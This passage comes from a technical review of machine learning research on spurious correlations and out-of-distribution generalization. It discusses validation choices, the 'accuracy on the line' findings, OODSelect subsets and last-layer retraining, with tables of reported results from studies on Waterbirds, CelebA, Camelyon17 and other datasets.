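The first factor should stay the same in new data, while the second and third depend on the proportions in the training set. In Waterbirds, if the background depends only on the type of bird, a land background multiplies the odds of "landbird" by about 19. The larger number of landbirds multiplies the odds by another 3.3. A classifier that follows these proportions will recognize a waterbird on land only if the core features favor "waterbird" by more than 62 to 1.

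The table lists the four basic shifts and how the algorithms affected worst-group accuracy when researchers had no group labels for training or validation.

| Shift | What is unusual about the training data | Gain over ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute usually accompanies one label | Consistent |
| Class imbalance | One label is rare | Consistent |
| Attribute imbalance | An attribute is rare, whatever the label | Little |
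| Attribute generalization | An attribute in the test data never occurs | None, or a loss |

On CelebA, which combines a spurious correlation with class imbalance, sampling the classes equally often raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1%. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with unequal classes, it raised accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3%. But on MultiNLI, which Yang and colleagues classify as a case of attribute imbalance, the best algorithm scored 66.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM.

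They also balanced the training of the last layer and the earlier layers separately. Balancing the last layer added 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 under class imbalance, while balancing the earlier layers added nothing. Under those two shifts, ERM had apparently learned usable features but weighted them badly. Under attribute imbalance, only balancing the earlier layers helped, by 1.1 points.

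### ID or OOD validation data

An engineer who chooses training settings and a checkpoint by in-distribution accuracy may select a model that has overfitted to the training domains. Validation data from another domain might prevent this.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

- Training-domain validation holds out some images from each training domain and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on them, which is ID validation.
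- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a model without each training domain in turn, tests it on the missing domain, and averages the results. The settings with the highest average then go into a final model trained on all the training domains.
- Oracle selection uses held-out images from the test domain. Real users do not have these, so it only indicates how much a better choice could gain.

The table gives ERM's OOD accuracy in percent. Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, consists of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in opposite ways in different domains.

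| Rule | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 52.0 | 69.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 34.2 | 68.7 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.7 |

ID validation did better than leave-one-domain-out validation, but Colored MNIST accounts for about four-fifths of the difference. That dataset has three domains, so the final model trains on two, while each model in leave-one-domain-out validation trains on only one. A model trained on one domain can learn a colour rule that is wrong in the other, and settings that limit this error may not suit a model trained on both. This probably explains the low score for leave-one-domain-out validation on Colored MNIST, but the experiment did not test it.

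The oracle gained 5.5 points on Terra Incognita, so ID validation can miss considerably better models. These gains came from different settings, not earlier stopping, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited the oracle to the final checkpoint of each run. DomainBed therefore does not measure how much accuracy a network loses by training too long.

WILDS takes its OOD validation data from additional domains. On Camelyon17, the network trains on data from three hospitals, a fourth supplies the OOD validation data, and a fifth supplies the test data. Koh and colleagues used the OOD validation score to choose the best epoch for each combination of settings, and then to choose the best combination. They compared this with tuning on ID validation data.

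| Dataset and measure | OOD score, ID validation | OOD score, OOD validation |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 65.8 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| FMoW, worst region | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| PovertyMap, correlation | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Amazon, 10th percentile of users | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Py150, accuracy on method and class names | 67.9 | 67.9 |

OOD validation was as good or better on all six. On Camelyon17 it also lowered ID accuracy from 98.7% to 93.2%, so the model that best fitted the training hospitals was not the best for the new hospital. This is consistent with overfitting to the training hospitals and with the falling accuracy that Teney and colleagues measured on the same dataset. But the OOD gain of 4.5 points has a standard error of about 2.5, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the settings and the stopping time.

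Koh and colleagues suggest that the two suites differ because WILDS datasets tend to have many more domains, whereas DomainBed has a few very different ones. For example, the validation cameras in WILDS resemble the test cameras more than the cartoons in DomainBed resemble the photographs. They also mention that the procedures differ. WILDS validates the same model that it tests, while leave-one-domain-out validation scores models trained on fewer domains and then trains a new one for testing. The results conflict less than the conclusions do, since the average differences are around a point or less except on Colored MNIST and Camelyon17.

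Accuracy on one extra domain is also a limited guide to accuracy on another. ERM averaged 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital, which Koh and colleagues had chosen for its distinctive images. Across ten seeds with the same settings, the standard deviation was 3.1 points at the validation hospital and 6.4 at the test hospital. Some runs did well at the test hospital, but researchers could not reliably identify them from the validation data.

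### Choosing a checkpoint by worst-class accuracy

The usual validation set contains examples from rare groups but often lacks group labels. Yang and colleagues found a simple substitute that uses class labels, which are always available. They compute accuracy separately for each class and stop training where the lowest of these accuracies is highest.

They applied several stopping rules to the same training runs and compared each rule with an oracle that had access to the best worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell short of the oracle.

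| Dataset | Highest worst-class accuracy | Highest overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CheXpert | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average | 1.8 | 15.0 |

The rule probably works because the worst group often belongs to the class on which the model does worst, as blond men do in CelebA. The rule made almost no difference on MetaShift, which has a spurious correlation but little class imbalance.

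These figures come closest to showing decline, among the suites' results, because they compare checkpoints within a run. On average, worst-group accuracy was 15 points lower at the checkpoint with the best overall accuracy than at the one the oracle selected. Noise cannot explain much of this gap, because it would also widen the gap for the worst-class rule, which was only 1.8 points. But the averages do not show whether the better checkpoint came earlier or later. If it came later, worst-group accuracy was still rising when overall accuracy peaked.

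### The trade-off with precision

A change in worst-group accuracy may also reflect a change in how readily the model predicts a class. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision across classes.

Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model flags 60 ill and 40 healthy patients, so its accuracy on ill patients and its precision are both 60%. A second model flags 85 ill and 170 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 85% on the ill and 81% on the healthy. Worst-class accuracy is higher for the second model, at 81% rather than 60%, but its precision is only 33%. The same network could produce both results with different decision thresholds, without any change in its features.

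Yang and colleagues therefore advise against judging a model by worst-group accuracy alone, especially in medicine. The same caution applies when worst-group accuracy falls during training, because the network may still be able to recognize the rare class but predict it less often. Measuring accuracy at several decision thresholds would help show whether the network has lost that ability.

### Conflicting rankings of methods

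*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared how methods ranked across SubpopBench datasets. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts. Results on the two datasets were negatively correlated overall.

Some of this conflict is expected, because NICO++ includes groups with no training examples, and the algorithms in SubpopBench did not help with that kind of shift. Noise may also contribute. NICO++ has 17,483 test images across 60 classes and six contexts, or about 49 per group. At 35% accuracy, the standard error for a group of that size is about 7 points, which is roughly the spread between methods.

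Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do. To define similarity, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

$$K = \log\frac{P(Y_{\mathrm{worst}}\mid X_{\mathrm{worst}}, M_{\mathrm{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\mathrm{worst}}\mid X_{\mathrm{worst}}, M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}$$

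*K* compares the probabilities that two models give to the correct labels in the worst test group. One model is trained by ERM and the other with more weight on rare groups. *K* is high when the weighting helps a lot, as on CelebA (2.39) and Waterbirds (1.32), and it is negative on NICO++ (−0.47).

ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, met none of the requirements. ERM's accuracy on it varied little between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. MultiNLI met the first two requirements but not the third. The case against MultiNLI is weaker because most of the other benchmarks contain images, and Bell and colleagues say that values of *K* from image and language networks are not comparable. *K* may also be low because weighting failed, for example through memorization, rather than because the spurious feature is harmless. Replacing the weighted model with one trained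 by group DRO gave almost identical values of *K*, but this does not rule out such a failure, since memorization can make both methods fail.

For a new dataset, they recommend measuring *K* and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. In six of eight trials, this choice beat the method with the best average over all benchmarks, by at most about 2 points. It did 3.6 points worse on MetaShift and 0.9 points worse on Citybirds, a variant of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds.

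### How much progress comes from pretraining

Newer methods score much higher on DomainBed than those from 2020, but they usually start from CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. Those images may include domains that are absent from the fine-tuning data. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked whether the methods learn features that work in new domains or mainly preserve what CLIP learned in pretraining.

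Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely CLIP's representation of each test image matched its representation of the correct label. This alignment predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data. They then split five DomainBed datasets into well-aligned and poorly aligned images. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

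| Model | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| MIRO with parameter averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Trained on the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood and MIRO both penalize changes from the pretrained model during fine-tuning. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly use pretrained features and learn few new ones that generalize. On poorly aligned images, the newer CLIPood had no advantage over an older combination of methods.

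Part of the difference between the columns is due to harder images, since even the model trained on the test domain lost 15 points. Most of the remaining problem is in one dataset, Terra Incognita. Without it, CLIPood's average is within half a point of the target-trained model's on well-aligned images and about 8 points lower on poorly aligned ones.

ERM began from the same network as CLIPood but finished about 10 points below it even on poorly aligned images, so pretraining is not the whole explanation. Over all images, ERM was also 6 points less accurate than CLIP without fine-tuning. Accuracy dropped on four of the five datasets and rose on Terra Incognita, where CLIP had been least accurate. As in the ImageNet experiments of Wortsman and colleagues, the model lost some of the accuracy it had before fine-tuning. For rare groups, Yang and colleagues found that larger pretraining datasets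 consistently raised worst-group accuracy.

Teterwak and colleagues also report a possible drawback of ID validation. SWAD, by Cha and colleagues, uses validation data from the training domains to choose which part of the training run to average weights over. On poorly aligned images it scored 51.1%, against 53.0% for a simpler method that averages all weights after the first 600 steps. Teterwak and colleagues attribute the difference to SWAD overfitting to the training domains when it makes this choice. The simpler method was better on all five datasets, but it also led by 1.2 points on well-aligned images, so SWAD's disadvantage is not limited to cases where pretraining helps least.

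## Comparisons of accuracy across many models

The strongest evidence against the problem being common comes from studies that test hundreds or thousands of models on the same pair of datasets. In most of them, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, so fitting the training domain better seems to help on other domains too. Later work disputes this interpretation. One study found large parts of the test data on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse, and according to another, the usual test sets lack harmful shifts.

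### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern image networks. They plotted each model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy against its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. On many datasets the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern researchers now call accuracy on the line.

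The line is straight only after a change of scale. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of errors, while going from 60% to 61% hardly changes it. The probit transform Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100% to reflect this. It replaces an accuracy *a* with the value below which a fraction *a* of a standard normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The fitted relation is

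$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) \approx \text{slope}\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \text{offset}$$

If the line relating in-distribution (ID) to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on a probit scale had a hypothetical slope of 0.8 and offset of −0.4, models with ID accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% would have OOD accuracies of 73%, 82% and 93%. Each model does worse on the new data, but models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy.

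The table shows how well a line fits on several datasets. R² is the share of the variation in probit-scaled OOD performance that the line accounts for.

| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (replica) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (images from another source) | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 (replica) | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects (computer-rendered objects) | Changed lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
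| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The FMoW result is relevant to rare groups as well as to new domains, because the worst region, generally Africa, has few training images.

Changing a model's size, regularization, optimizer or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks after every epoch, and the checkpoints followed the same line with an R² of 0.99. They found the same stability for FMoW, YCB-Objects, CINIC-10 and images with artificial fog.

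### Why a line might appear, and where it breaks down

A simple model shows how the line can arise. Suppose that the examples of two classes form round Gaussian clouds in *d* dimensions, centred at **μ** and −**μ**, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·**μ** / σ‖θ‖). In the new domain the centre becomes α**μ** + β**Δ**, where **Δ** is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

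$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The last factor in the second term is typically about 1/√*d*, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed weights. In 10,000 dimensions this factor is about 0.01, so the second term is close to zero.

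The argument holds only if the shift is independent of what the classifier has learned. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows the models can choose a shift that breaks the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. A shift that reverses a spurious feature's correlation with the label could break it without an adversary, because training has given that feature a large weight.

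The line also fits poorly when the noise has a different covariance from the images. Images vary much more in some directions than in others, so equal noise in every direction does the most harm to classifiers that rely on directions in which images vary little. On CIFAR-10, R² was 0.44 with equal noise in every direction and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images.

Camelyon17 is the clearest exception on real data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the unseen hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed this variation, but strong data augmentation reduced it. The clearest evidence of OOD accuracy falling with longer training also comes from this dataset.

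Models can be biased toward their training data even where accuracy under shift rises linearly with accuracy on the original test set. ImageNet includes the CIFAR-10 classes, so Miller and colleagues could test ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 and its replica without training them on either. These networks also did worse on the replica, but their accuracy dropped less than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues conclude that the usual drop comes partly from training on CIFAR-10 and partly from harder images in the replica. The part that comes from training can persist while accuracy on both test sets rises.

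### A search for inverse relations in 172 dataset pairs

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, extended the comparison to many more shifts. They took nine image architectures pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They saw four patterns:

- On some pairs, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy along a clear line.
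- On others, ID accuracy was nearly the same for every network, usually close to 100%, while OOD accuracy varied.
- On some, OOD accuracy was close to zero for every network, whatever its ID accuracy.
- On the rest, the two accuracies had almost no relation.

Wenzel and colleagues never saw out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy systematically fall as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose. Averaged over tasks, the architectures ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of data. The best had an error of 10.1% on ID data and 36.4% on OOD data, and the worst had 14.5% and 44.3%. They conclude that the risk of overfitting to the fine-tuning data appears small and that maximizing ID accuracy is still a good strategy. They allow that trade-offs may exist, but doubt that they are common in test sets that were not chosen adversarially.

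This is strong evidence that large inverse relations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are rare among finished, well-tuned networks on these datasets. It is weaker evidence that small inverse relations are rare, because in-distribution accuracy hardly varied on some dataset pairs, and Wenzel and colleagues used only four combinations of learning rate and training length per architecture, chosen to include the best performers. Teney and colleagues criticized this kind of selection for removing the variation that could reveal a decline in out-of-distribution accuracy.

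Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other OOD datasets for the same task predicted OOD accuracy more reliably than ID accuracy did. It also added information that ID accuracy lacked, so ID accuracy is an incomplete predictor even where it rises with OOD accuracy.

### How a rising total can hide a decline

The plots of Miller and of Wenzel and their colleagues usually show one OOD accuracy for each model, averaged over a whole test set. Such an average can hide a decline in part of the data, much as average ID accuracy can hide one in a minority group. Suppose that, from weaker to stronger models, accuracy on 70% of the OOD data rises from 70% to 85%, while accuracy on the other 30% falls from 50% to 35%. Total OOD accuracy is then

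- weaker model: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%
- stronger model: 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 35% = 70%

The total rises by 6 points even though the stronger model is 15 points worse on almost a third of the data.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts in real test sets using OODSelect, a method that needs no group labels.

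1. Train many models on the same ID data, varying the architecture, pretraining and settings. The number ranged from 710 to 4,200 per dataset.
2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Give each OOD example *j* a selection weight *s<sub>j</sub>* between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible.
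4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

The third step minimizes

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\ \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where both accuracies are on the probit scale and *S* is the desired number of examples. Without the second term, the optimizer could settle for a handful of unusual images.

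Models learned from four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, and a fifth collection supplied the OOD data. Across models, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 OOD images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. That subset made up about 77% of its test set, the largest share for any dataset in the comparison. On Terra Incognita, the wildlife photographs from DomainBed, the correlation was 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images, about 16% of the total.

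For each dataset, the next table lists the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below. It uses the detailed results, which differ slightly from the X-ray figures just given. A few extreme models can strongly affect the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The rank correlation is less sensitive to them because it uses only the order of the models. VLCS contains photographs of five kinds of object from four collections.

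| OOD data | Correlation, full set | Largest inverse subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
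| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. That is true for CivilComments and the X-rays, but on PACS and at hospital 5 the rank correlation is positive. A minority of unusual models probably produces the negative correlation on these two subsets, so the results there are weak evidence that better models generally do worse on them.

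### Does the search create the result?

An optimizer that searches tens of thousands of images for inverse relations with ID accuracy might find them in any dataset. Even if every image became easier as ID accuracy rose, some would by chance be classified correctly mostly by weaker models, and the optimizer would select those.

Separate test models guard against chance selection. If the negative relation were due to chance, it would turn positive again among models that were not used in the selection. On the X-rays it remained strongly negative. It also stayed negative, though weaker, when the selection models and the test models came from different families of architecture, such as ResNets and vision transformers. On PACS, the search found only a small and doubtful subset. Chance selection therefore cannot explain the main results.

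The second control used random subsets of each size. Once these were reasonably large, their correlations were close to those of the full test sets, so a subset's small size alone does not make the relation negative.

The third control, choosing the images that models misclassify most often, is less convincing. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report correlations near zero for these images and conclude that their method does not merely find difficult or mislabeled examples. But many of the smaller subsets have a correlation of exactly zero, as one would expect if every model got every image wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. In subsets of 2,500 to 10,000 hard X-rays, the correlation was between −0.30 and −0.44. Difficulty alone therefore produced a moderate negative correlation, though much weaker than the −0.95 to −0.99 that OODSelect found at the same sizes.

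The inverse relation seems to depend on training on the ID data. Wrong labels could also produce it, without any spurious feature, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. In that case, better vision-language models should also have done worse on the selected images. But vision-language models that had not been trained on the ID data showed positive correlations on these images, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn, however, that these models may have seen the public datasets during pretraining.

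Labeling conventions remain a possible explanation, because the X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines. A model that learned the guidelines of the first four collections more exactly could disagree more often with the labels in the fifth. That would still be a kind of overfitting to the training domains, but to their labeling conventions rather than to a misleading feature of the images.

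On the X-rays, the correlation was −0.99 for a subset of 30,000 images and rose as the subset grew, reaching about zero at 60,000. A subset with a negative correlation can include many images on which better models do better, as long as the others outweigh them. If accuracy fell by 4 points on 30,000 images and rose by 2 points on another 25,000, the overall average would still fall by 1.3 points. The result therefore does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of the X-rays. The correlation also does not measure the size of a decline, since a very consistent fall of half a point can have a correlation near −1.

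It is only partly clear what the selected images have in common. In Terra Incognita, they include bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the remaining images tend to show centred animals in daylight. Among the X-rays, 68% of the selected images had the label for less common pleural conditions, compared with 61% of the full set, a real but modest difference. The share of X-rays without any abnormality was almost the same in the selected images and the full set (39% and 38%), so a general tendency to report more or fewer abnormalities is unlikely to explain the result.

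### Benchmarks without the harmful shift

OODSelect analyzes examples within the usual test sets, whereas Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, question whether those sets are suitable. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in its training data, including spurious ones, and still do well on the OOD data. Such a benchmark cannot distinguish a model that relies on spurious features from one that ignores them.

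One paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition. In the new domain, the spurious feature must have either the opposite relation to the label or a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio.

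A small calculation shows why "sufficiently" matters. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each equal the label (+1 or −1) plus independent noise with variance 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature reaches an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%, in every domain. The classifier with the best ID accuracy weights the two features equally and reaches Φ(√2), or 92.1%. If the spurious feature in a new domain equals *m* times the label plus noise of the same variance, the second classifier's accuracy there is Φ((1 + *m*)/√2).

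| Spurious signal *m* in the new domain | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 (half as strong) | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| 0 (absent) | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The two classifiers are equally accurate when *m* is about 0.41. On a benchmark that halves the spurious signal, the classifier that relies on it would be more accurate, and higher ID accuracy would go with higher OOD accuracy. But the same classifier would be no better than chance in a domain that reversed the signal.

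Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays using chest tubes as a cue, though doctors insert these tubes only after making the diagnosis. This flaw would show up in tests on untreated patients, but not in tests at a new hospital that also X-rays mostly treated patients.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most showed accuracy on the line, so the researchers judged those datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They listed the few that were well specified and suggested looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change how features relate to labels. According to Stanford HAI, they also advised against averaging results over datasets, because an average can hide the few that don't show accuracy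 on the line.

Accuracy on the line may reflect how shifts usually behave in practice rather than a flaw in the benchmarks. The shifts in WILDS come from real applications, and if few of them reverse a spurious feature, perhaps few shifts in practice do. Discarding every benchmark that shows accuracy on the line as misspecified would also risk circular reasoning, because it would exclude in advance any evidence that spurious features are usually harmless.

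The two sides are partly answering different questions. An engineer who wants to know how a model will probably do at the next hospital needs a representative sample of hospitals, and accuracy on the line is useful for that prediction. An engineer who wants to know whether the model relies on chest tubes needs a sample that includes patients without them, however rare such patients are. The existing benchmarks are not a random sample of real shifts, so they cannot establish how often harmful shifts occur. The X-ray subsets suggest that a harmful shift can occur within a test set whose overall accuracy looks normal.

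The absence of accuracy on the line does not prove that a benchmark tests for spurious features. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negatively correlated.

### Why these comparisons cannot settle what happens during training

A correlation across finished models compares different networks with each other, not with their own earlier checkpoints, so it can miss a fall in OOD accuracy as an individual network trains, as Teney and colleagues showed on Camelyon17. A plot of final checkpoints can even show OOD accuracy rising with in-distribution accuracy, because better architectures or pretraining can raise both by more than overlong training lowers OOD accuracy.

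The checkpoints that Miller and colleagues tested after every epoch are more direct evidence, and they make a large late decline in OOD accuracy unlikely on the datasets they used. A small decline could still go undetected, because most of the variation in a run comes from its early epochs. In a hypothetical run with 15 checkpoints, ID accuracy rises from 50% to 94% over the first ten, and OOD accuracy follows a perfect probit line up to 86.4%. Over the last five, ID accuracy rises to 95% while OOD accuracy falls steadily to 84.4%. A line fitted to all 15 checkpoints still has an R² of 0.99.

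These results also do not contradict the declines measured elsewhere, which mostly occurred under different conditions. LaBonte and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy collapse when training repeated or upweighted a rare class. Teney and colleagues saw OOD accuracy fall on Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues had found no linear relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy.

The inverse relations that OODSelect finds have the same limitation. If stronger models do worse than weaker ones on some X-rays, their accuracy on those X-rays may have fallen during training, or it may have risen more slowly from the start. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have released their subsets, so researchers could distinguish these possibilities by training new networks and measuring accuracy on the selected images after every epoch.

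## What remedies reveal about the cause

Comparisons between models can show that accuracy on a group is low without showing why. Remedies offer evidence about the reason, because each one acts on a supposed cause. If networks never learn the core feature, retraining only their last layer should not help. If they fail because they memorize minority examples, preventing memorization should help even when the groups stay unequal in size. However, researchers designed most of these methods to raise worst-group accuracy, not to separate causes, and several change more than one thing at once.

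### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used their method, deep feature reweighting, to test whether networks that rely on spurious features have also learned the core features.

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the unbalanced training data.
2. Discard the last layer and keep all the others fixed.
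3. Train a new last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from every group, using logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

They repeat the third step on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Retrained, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Retrained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
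| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The new last layer can only recombine existing features, which must already contain enough information to classify most minority examples. On Waterbirds and CelebA, most errors on minority examples came from how the original last layer weighted these features. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points, as one would expect if the new layer relied less on a spurious feature that helps with the majority.

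A second test replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. On these images, a network trained on ordinary Waterbirds data had a worst-group accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the usual test images. A network trained without any minority examples scored 94.0% on grey and 38.4% on the usual images. Both could recognize birds about as well as a network trained with balanced backgrounds (94.7%), but a misleading background often influenced their predictions more than the bird did.

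### Features from pretraining

These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognize birds there. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. Training the other layers on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. On CelebA, the best network without such training reached 88.3%, and the best with it reached 92.2%. Success after retraining the last layer therefore shows that the core features are present, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a network would learn them from the biased data alone.

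Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random parameters on images that showed a simple digit above a core feature, like those in Shah and colleagues' simplicity-bias experiments. When the digit predicted the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was zero. A new last layer could still recover the core feature when that feature was another digit or an item of clothing, but did much worse when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit did not match the label in 1% or 5% of the training images, a new last layer recovered all three kinds of core feature almost as well as a network trained without the digits. A perfectly reliable spurious feature can thus keep a network from learning a much more complex core feature well, but in these experiments a few exceptions prevented this.

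Some information also disappears before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024, *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*) trained the new classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Texture is another example. An ImageNet network followed shape 21.4% of the time when an image's shape and texture suggested different classes. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

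### The late decline is mostly in the last layer

Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layers of models to find out what group DRO and similar methods change. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO with early stopping. Retraining each model's last layer on balanced data changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across their datasets, no specialized method was more than 1 or 2 points better than ERM after retraining, so these methods had mainly improved the last layer.

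Under several weighting methods, worst-group accuracy fell late in training. After the last layer was retrained, however, the final checkpoints were about as good as the early-stopped ones. The decline therefore came from a change in how the last layer weighted the network's features, and the network still held the information about the core feature.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* reports a similar recovery after class balancing made worst-group accuracy collapse. On CelebA, upweighting the rarer class left ERM with very poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining the last layer with balanced classes brought it back to within one standard deviation of the best ERM network. LaBonte and colleagues believe the network had overfitted the few blond men in its training data. If so, the overfitting did not erase the features needed to recognize blond men it had not seen.

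This recovery is compatible with Teney and colleagues' finding that the trade-off on CivilComments depends on training the earlier layers. Training those layers may make a spurious feature easier to use without removing the core feature.

### Balance in the held-out data

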